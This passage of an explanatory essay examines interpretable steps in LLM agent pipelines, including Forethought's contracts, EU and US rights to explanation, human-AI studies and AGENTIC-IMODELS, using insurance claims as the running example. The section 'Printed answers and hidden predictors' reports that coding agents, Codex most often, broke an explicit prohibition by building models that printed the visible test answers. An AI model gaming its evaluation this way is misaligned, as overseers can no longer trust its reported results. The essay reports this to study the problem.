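4. Before each task, the program checks the scratchpad for what the task requires. The update requires the passenger's date of birth, which came with the reservation. If a fact is absent, the program tries to fetch it and checks again. If a requirement is not met, the program reports the task as blocked and goes on to the next one.
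5. A small model chooses the tool. Code looks for each detail that the tool needs, first in the user's message and then in the scratchpad, and calls the tool only when it has them all.

The new name comes from the message and the date of birth from the scratchpad. The user never mentioned the date of birth, so an agent that worked only from the message could have left it out or invented one. The general language model that talks to the user writes the response from the finished trace and takes no part in this loop.

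On artificial test cases, the five small models gave exactly the expected output between 87.4% and 100% of the time, depending on the operation. If a request used each model once, and errors were independent and unchecked, all five outputs would be right about 73% of the time.

Bhat and colleagues ran the system on four benchmark suites for agents that call tools. τ²-Bench covers airline, retail and telecom customer service. Two versions of BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, test agents on conversations in which later requests depend on earlier ones, and LiveMCPBench tests whether agents can navigate a large collection of tools. The table gives the average scores of the five language models they tested both with and without Forethought.

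| Language model | Prompted directly | With Forethought | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34.9 | 72.9 | 109% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.2 | 72.7 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 6% |

The median gain is 32%. The best result, 76.8, is almost identical to the 76.7 that the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 scored when prompted directly. Haiku's score rose from 53.5 to 98.0 on the telecom tasks but fell slightly on LiveMCPBench and the older BFCL test.

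The five models that write the response differ by 37 points when prompted directly, but by only 4 with Forethought. Forethought's five small models and the code around them are the same in every case, so they probably affect the result much more than the model that writes the response does.

### What the contracts add

Bhat and colleagues removed the contracts, requirement checks and error recovery to separate the effect of splitting from the effect of checking. The same small models ran in the same order, but each one used the previous step's output without checking it. The averages below cover the airline and retail tasks and the newer BFCL test.

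| Set-up | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted directly | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| Split into steps, no contracts | 39.1 | 66.4 |
| Split into steps, with contracts | 77.7 | 82.4 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, splitting the task without checking the steps scored 20 points lower than a plain prompt. On the BFCL test alone, the score fell from 61 to 14. When contracts checked the steps, splitting scored 18 points higher than a plain prompt. In this case, the critics' doubts therefore hold only for unchecked steps.

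Haiku gained 3 points from unchecked splitting, so the damage depends on which model receives the trace. Haiku may disregard a faulty trace more readily, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also removed all the safeguards at once, so an insurer can't tell from the results whether to focus on contracts, checking requirements or retries.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Three of the four researchers work for CoreThink AI, the company that developed the system, and each score comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or so means little. The set-ups with Forethought also have five trained models that the plain-prompt set-ups lack. Bhat and colleagues partly address this by giving the same artificial training data to GEPA, a tool that improves prompts automatically. With GEPA's prompts, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 56.6 across all the benchmarks, compared with 72.7 for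 Forethought. The training data alone therefore does not explain the gain, but the extra models still might. A fairer test would run the same program with ordinary prompted models in place of the trained ones.

They don't report running costs or delays either. They had to work through 300 scenarios by hand to build the system, and they have not tried it on tools it was not built for. An insurer would have to include that manual work in the price.

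### What a contract cannot check

Forethought's control flow is transparent. An engineer can read the loop, see why one task ran before another, and know that the program never calls a tool with a detail missing. But small language models make the harder judgements, such as what the user wants and which tool fits, so those judgements are not transparent.

Bhat and colleagues themselves distinguish the structural properties, which code guarantees, from the small models' judgements, which only test results support. An output can satisfy its contract and still be wrong, and they did not measure how often that happens. Suppose the letter about the burst hose gives 12 April as the date of the loss and 14 April as the date of the plumber's visit. If step 1 extracts 14 April as the date of the loss, the output passes both checks because it is a valid date that appears in the letter.

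A stricter contract could require the model to quote the sentence that contains the date, and code could confirm that the sentence is in the letter. A claims handler could then see at once that the model had picked a sentence about the plumber. But code cannot, in general, decide which sentence describes the loss. If the insurer uses another language model to decide, nobody can inspect how that model reaches its judgement either.

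The contracts do not cover the response to the user. The general language model receives the trace but may ignore parts of it, and the experiments did not measure how often it does. In the claims pipeline, the letter to the claimant could give the wrong reason even if every step were right.

### Exact calculations on a model's guesses

A step can be completely transparent and still depend on numbers that a language model made up. In game theory, for example, a program can solve a game exactly if it has a small payoff matrix, which lists what each side gains or loses for every combination of choices. But a language model may have written that matrix from a description in words.

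Suppose an insurer wants to know what share of small claims to investigate. A language model reads a description of the problem and writes this invented matrix. The first number in each cell is the insurer's result and the second is the claimant's, in pounds, compared with paying an honest claim.

| | Claimant is honest | Claimant adds £600 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays | 0, 0 | −600, +600 |
| Insurer investigates | −60, 0 | −60, −1,800 |

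If the insurer investigates a share q of claims, a claimant gains nothing on average by adding £600 when

(1 − q) × 600 = q × 1,800.

This gives q = 600 / 2,400 = 25%. Investigating costs the insurer £60, so it breaks even when one claimant in ten adds £600 (0.10 × £600 = £60). These two shares, whose arithmetic anyone can check, are the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

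But the £1,800 loss for a caught claimant is the model's guess at the cost of a rejected claim and a damaged record. If the guess had been £600, the same calculation would have led the insurer to investigate 50% of claims. The solver is exact in both cases, but calling its result "mathematically optimal" would give a false impression of certainty.

Writing the guess down has an advantage over asking a language model directly how many claims to investigate. A fraud specialist can see the £1,800, question it, and replace it or try a range of values. The guess would matter little if every plausible figure led to roughly the same answer, but here the answer doubles across the range, so the insurer should find out what claimants actually lose before it uses the result.

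The same applies when a language model fills in a field for the points score, where fixed cutoffs can make a small error matter. If the model reads a claim for £1,950 as £2,050, the table adds 2 points, which may be enough to send the claimant to an investigator.

An insurer should therefore test a transparent step on the inputs that step will receive in the pipeline. A points table that is right in 90% of cases when people fill in the fields may be less accurate when a language model fills them in, and only the accuracy measured with the model's entries applies to the pipeline.

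### Explaining a run by its trace

People often explain a single prediction with feature weights, which show how much each input contributed, as in the claimant's list of points. But in a pipeline, a decision may depend on something that happened before the score was calculated, which the weights do not show.

Suppose a neighbour suffers the same loss as the woman with the burst hose, under an equally new policy, but attaches photographs of her receipts. Her claim also goes to an investigator. The feature weights are 3 points for the new policy, 2 for the sum and 2 for missing receipts. They are correct, but they don't explain why the pipeline thought she had no receipts. An invented trace does:

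| Step | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract, first attempt | No output: the photographs did not open | Failed |
| 1. Extract, second attempt | Loss on 12 April, £2,400, no receipts | Passed |
| 2. Look up | Policy started on 3 March | Passed |
| 3. Check conditions | In force, covered, within the limit | Passed |
| 4. Score | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | Passed |
| 5. Route | Investigator | Passed |

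On its second attempt, the program read only the letter and recorded that there were no receipts. The contract accepted this because "no receipts" is a permitted value. A handler who reads the trace can see that the insurer, not the claimant, caused the problem.

She can also test that explanation by changing the entry for receipts and rerunning steps 4 and 5. The new score is 5, so the case goes to a handler. This test works reliably because both steps are code. Bhat and colleagues design their steps to keep no hidden memory, partly so that engineers can replay a run like this.

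The trace shows where an error entered, but the insurer may have several ways to fix it. It could convert the photographs to another format, add "unreadable" as a permitted value, or send every claim with a failed attachment to a person. The essay *task composition*, which draws on practical experience with such systems, warns against blaming failures on a single component. A poor result may come from the prompt and the model together, and improving either may fix it. Developers may have to change the prompts, tools and model at the same time.

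Feature weights become useful again when the insurer looks at many claims. If it collects 10,000 traces and finds that missing receipts contributed to most referrals, it knows which field to examine first. It can then count from the traces how many of those claims had an attachment that failed to open.

A trace differs from a model's written reasoning because the surrounding program records it. If the trace contains a 7 from step 4, then step 4 did pass a 7 to step 5. The trace can't show how a language model arrived at that number, though, and any reasoning it stores has the same weaknesses as other written reasoning.

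The handler also needs to know that the claimant received the reasons recorded in the trace. If the points score determined the decision, the insurer can have code copy the list of points into the reply at step 6 and have the language model write only the sentences around it.

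## Who has to understand the step

Once code copies the list of points into the reply, the claimant has a true account of her score, but it may not help her. "Policy less than 60 days old: 3" may mean very little to her, though it means a lot to a claims handler. A regulator wants to know how the table affects claimants in general. A second language model may also have to read the step, for example to write the reply or audit the pipeline. Whether a step is interpretable therefore depends on who reads it and what that reader has to do.

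### What a claimant can demand in the EU

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was good.

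An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. He also wanted her to get a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own.

The EU court took a different approach. It held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because its purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Four consequences matter for the choice of a step:

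- A company can't meet the duty merely by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- In a case like this one, a national court may accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person gets to see. A national law cannot rule out access in general.

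If the insurer sold its policies in Austria, the right would cover decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a claim would probably qualify, but sending it to an investigator might not. Putting a claims handler at the end of the pipeline may not remove the duty. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A court might reason similarly about a handler who always follows the score.

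The points table meets this duty easily because the insurer can name the five facts it used and tell the claimant that receipts would have lowered her score from 7 to 5. But a transparent model does not meet the duty automatically. If the insurer used an additive model with 17 curves and 136 maps and sent her all of them, it would be doing roughly what the court called insufficient. She needs a plain-language explanation of the few terms that raised her score.

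A language-model step is harder to defend, although the judgment does not rule it out. The insurer could rerun the step with changed facts and report which changes lower the score. This resembles the kind of account the court was willing to accept. The model's one-sentence reason is weaker evidence, because the duty concerns what the company actually applied, and written reasons can leave out a real cause. An authority checking the insurer's account can read the points table in minutes, but for the language model it would have to rely on the prompt, the trace and test results.

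### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. According to *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

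Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require a fully automated decision, so it can also apply when a person decides with the help of a score. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 adds little, partly because the EU court has interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions broadly.

The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear than it used to be. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act. The text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but it doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did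 not postpone still apply from 2 August 2026.

Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. People therefore probably cannot use the right in practice until December 2027, although this is not stated in the Omnibus and a court may have to decide.

Even then, the Act will apply to high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the date, later units of the same design are also exempt. A company that swaps the language model inside such a system may lose this exemption if the swap counts as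 a significant change.

Annex III includes credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing, but not home insurance claims, so Article 86 is more likely to affect a bank's pipeline than the insurer's. The bank could use its trace to explain the system's role, whichever kind of model produced the score. To explain the main elements of the decision, it would also need to know which facts most affected the score, which a readable model shows directly.

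### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have for decades entitled rejected applicants in the United States to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

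The commentary also suggests a way to pick the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. In this invented example, the pass mark is 65:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limits in use | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 15 | 7 |
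| Time in current job | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Late payments | 20 | 18 | none |
| Total | 47 | 66 | |

The lender would tell her that she uses too much of her available credit and that her credit history is too short. Any additive model allows this calculation, because each factor has its own points. A language model that reads the whole application and answers "47" does not supply the second column. The lender could estimate each factor's effect by rerunning the model with changed facts, but would have to show that nothing else in the application was a principal reason.

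Some lenders let a score decide the clear applications and defer those in a grey band to a person. If that person refuses the loan, the commentary requires the reasons to come from both the score and the person's assessment. A lender that defers to a language model instead would probably face the same duty. Its refusals of these borderline applicants would then be the hardest to explain.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that checking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough if it isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether each circular is still in effect before relying on it. The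 duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies even if the circulars have been withdrawn.

### The person who works with the step

A claims handler has different needs from the claimant. She has to predict how the step will treat a claim and, above all, notice when it is wrong. There is experimental evidence that a readable model helps people predict what it will do, but not that it helps them notice its errors.

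Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, but everyone got the same facts about each apartment. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

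People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow good predictions more closely than people who saw no weights. They were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. For example, the model priced one test apartment far too high because it had an unusual combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who saw the weights corrected that price less.

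The researchers suspect information overload. A participant who is busy multiplying the number of bathrooms by its weight may not notice that the apartment is unusual. When the researchers pointed out the unusual inputs to participants in a further experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared.

The same could happen at step 4. Suppose the extraction step misreads the sofa's price, and the claim becomes £24,000 instead of £2,400. The points table still adds 2 points, because both sums are above £2,000. A handler who checks the addition will find it correct, and she may approve the score without noticing that no ordinary sofa costs £24,000. A warning that the sum is ten times the usual amount for such a claim would probably help her more than the list of points.

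Training in machine learning does not remove the problem. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) used interviews with a small group and then a survey of 197 people to study data scientists who used plots of additive models and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Some took the existence of a plot as a sign that the model was ready for use.

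The form of a readable model also affects how quickly people can use it. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, had people work through sets of rules that varied in length and structure. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than repeated mentions of the same variable. Splitting the insurer's tree on a "claim intensity" that combines the sum with the policy's age makes the tree shorter, but handlers may take longer to use it.

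Explanations added to a black box have a similar weakness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI assistant to help them judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. A fluent reason from the language model at step 4 could easily do the same to a tired handler.

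A later paper, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The combination tended to do better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse where they were less accurate. An insurer that sends difficult claims to a handler should therefore first find out whether she judges those claims better than the model does.

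These results are consistent with Rudin's experience with the electrical grid, because her team could study its models at length, while a handler has only a few minutes for each claim. A readable model can help the analyst who maintains it even if it doesn't help the handler.

Most participants in these experiments were also online workers or students doing short, unfamiliar tasks, and an experienced handler may react differently. The insurer could test its own staff by planting errors in old claims, showing half the handlers the full list of points and the other half only the score, and counting how many errors each group catches. It would need a lot of claims, because with 100 planted errors in each group, a difference between 60% and 70% caught could easily be due to chance.

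### A language model as the reader

In an agent pipeline, the next reader of a step is often another language model. At step 6, for example, a model has to turn the points into a letter. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues gave GPT-4 the curves of an additive model as text and found that it could describe them, answer questions about them and point out suspicious patterns. Additive models suit this because each curve makes sense on its own, so a program can send the curves one at a time.

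GPT-4 was reading a kind of model designed for people. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) went further and had coding agents invent models for other agents to read. Chandan Singh of Microsoft Research led both this work and the earlier Aug-imodels project.

The system needs a measure of how well a language model can read a fitted model. Singh and colleagues define it as the share of tests that a language model passes when it sees only the text the fitted model prints about itself. A test works like this:

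1. A program generates artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3a + 2b plus noise, with a third input c that has no effect.
2. It fits the model to this data. A simple linear model might print y = 2.98a + 1.97b + 0.03c + 0.01.
3. A language model, normally GPT-4o, reads the printed text and answers a question about the model, such as what it predicts for a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.
4. The program compares the answer with the correct one, here 5.97, and allows a small error.

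There are 200 tests in six groups:

| What the language model has to do | Tests |
|---|---|
| Predict the output for given inputs | 43 |
| Do so for more complicated functions | 37 |
| Say which inputs matter, and in which direction | 32 |
| Say how the output changes when an input changes | 32 |
| Find the input that would produce a given output | 28 |
| Describe the structure of the model | 28 |

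The fifth group shows why the form of the text matters. In one example, GPT-4o passed three tests on a linear equation but failed to work backwards from an output to the input, although the equation contained all the information it needed. The same question is easier to answer with a decision tree, because the possible outputs appear at the ends of its branches.

Singh and colleagues then asked a coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, to improve a short Python program that fits a model, makes predictions and prints a description. The agent edited the program, measured its accuracy and reading score, recorded both and tried again, typically 50 to 200 times. The prompt told it to build something new instead of adjusting the settings of a known method. The agent could see 43 of the tests during this search, and the researchers withheld the other 157.

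They measured accuracy on 65 tables of at most 1,000 rows each, where the task is to predict a number. Nine runs produced 467 new models, which they compared with 16 existing ones. The error rank below is a model's average position among all 483, scaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The reading score comes from the 157 hidden tests.

| Model | Error rank | Reading score |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
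| HingeEBM, built by Claude Code | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, built by Codex | 0.36 | 0.80 |

TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model, predicted best among the existing methods but was nearly impossible to read. HingeEBM was nearly as accurate and had four times the reading score. Ordinary linear regression had a reading score of 0.69, about the same as HingeEBM, but the most readable existing models had much worse error ranks, between 0.60 and 0.82.

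A rank of 0.19 means HingeEBM placed about 92nd on average, while TabPFN-2.5 placed about 77th. These ranks do not show how much larger HingeEBM's errors were, and many of the models in between were close relatives of HingeEBM from the same search. The existing methods also ran with their default settings.

The gains persisted when Singh and colleagues tested the 103 models from one run on 16 new tables. One of the models, SmartAdditive, passed 69% of the hidden tests, compared with 49% for the standard EBM, and its accuracy stayed competitive. A claims handler can study an EBM as a set of plots, but the same curves make a long printout that is hard for a language model to use. The successful new models keep their text short through hard limits, such as a maximum tree depth or a fixed number of bends in a curve.

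GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. With GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 in its place, the scores correlated strongly with the original ones (0.83 and 0.85). The ranking of the models therefore seems fairly stable, even if a stronger reader would pass more tests overall. An agent that can run code can also answer many of these questions more easily by calling the model and looking at the result.

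### Better analyses with readable tools

A high reading score is useful only if agents do better work with the models. Singh and colleagues tested this on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. They gave four agents a package of ten new models and compared the results with those from standard tools. GPT-4o graded each analysis against the experts' for correctness, completeness and clarity.

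| Agent | Gain in average grade |
|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 7.9% |

All four agents improved on all 13 datasets. One reason is that HingeEBM prints a signed number for every input. On a mortgage dataset, this drew the agents' attention to a small effect of gender, and the Gemini agent's grade rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10.

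To check whether the prompt helped merely by recommending a package, the researchers used the same wording to recommend two established packages of readable models instead. The two Copilot agents' grades changed by −2.4% to 3.4%, and Codex gained just under 3%. The new models therefore account for most of the improvement.

Among the agents, Codex with GPT-5.3 had the strongest initial results and gained the least, which suggests that newer models may gain even less. GPT-4o was both the usual reader in the tests and the judge of the analyses. Text that suits GPT-4o might therefore earn better grades for that reason alone, although GPT-4o had the experts' analyses as a reference.

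### Printed answers and hidden predictors

The coding agent could see the 43 development tests, and it sometimes cheated by inventing a model that printed the answers as part of its description. The prompt had explicitly forbidden this. Codex did it most often, when running at its highest reasoning effort. The cheating was detectable because these models scored much lower on the hidden tests. Among the remaining models, scores on the two sets of tests correlated at 0.65.

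A reader of the printed text could at least notice a list of answers unrelated to the data. It is harder to notice the second problem, which is that eight of the ten models in the package have descriptions designed separately from their predictions. SmartAdditive prints a curve as a single number if a straight line fits it well enough, and as a short table otherwise. HingeEBM prints one slope per input but predicts with a more precise model whose curves bend. Other models print a one-line equation that only approximates the real calculation.

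Suppose the insurer used a model of the second kind. In this invented case, the predictor adds nothing for claims up to £2,000, and one point for every £1,000 above that. If past claims are spread evenly between zero and £4,000, the straight line that fits this best is

points = 0.5 × (sum / £1,000) − 0.5.

| Sum claimed | Points the predictor adds | Points according to the printed line |
|---|---|---|
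| £1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| £2,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
| £2,400 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| £4,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

According to the printed line, claiming £1,000 less would lower a claimant's score by half a point. In fact, it would make no difference to the score of someone claiming £2,000, and it would lower the score of someone claiming £4,000 by a whole point.

HingeEBM pairs a predictor with a simpler printed approximation of it, which brings back the gap between model and explanation that transparent models were meant to close. Rudin objected to the same gap in explained black boxes. HingeEBM's error rank of 0.19 was measured on the predictor, but its reading score of 0.71 was measured on the printed text. An insurer that quoted the text to an Austrian claimant might not be describing the procedure it had applied.

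The tests limit how far the text can diverge from the predictor, but they do not rule out a difference. Many of them compare the reader's answer with the fitted model's prediction, so a very misleading description would fail. Others compare it with the formula that generated the artificial data, and a description could pass those even if the predictor had learned something slightly different. All the reading tests use artificial data, so they do not show how far the text and the predictor diverge on real claims.

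The insurer can fix this simply by using the printed equation as the scoring step and measuring the equation's accuracy. If the equation is nearly as accurate as the hidden predictor, the insurer loses little and gets a truly transparent step. If it is much less accurate, the printed text left out something that mattered. SmartAdditive's approach is also safer if the program prints a table whenever the straight line would be wrong by more than, say, a tenth of a point.

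Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can read their models, leaving this to future user studies. Short equations and tables may well suit people too. But a language model can work through 20 inputs to four decimal places, which a claimant will not do, and the apartment experiments showed that even people who can simulate a model may miss its mistakes. A reading score of 0.71 therefore supports letting an agent at step 6 work from the printed text, once that text matches the calculation. The insurer still has to test the finished letter on claimants.
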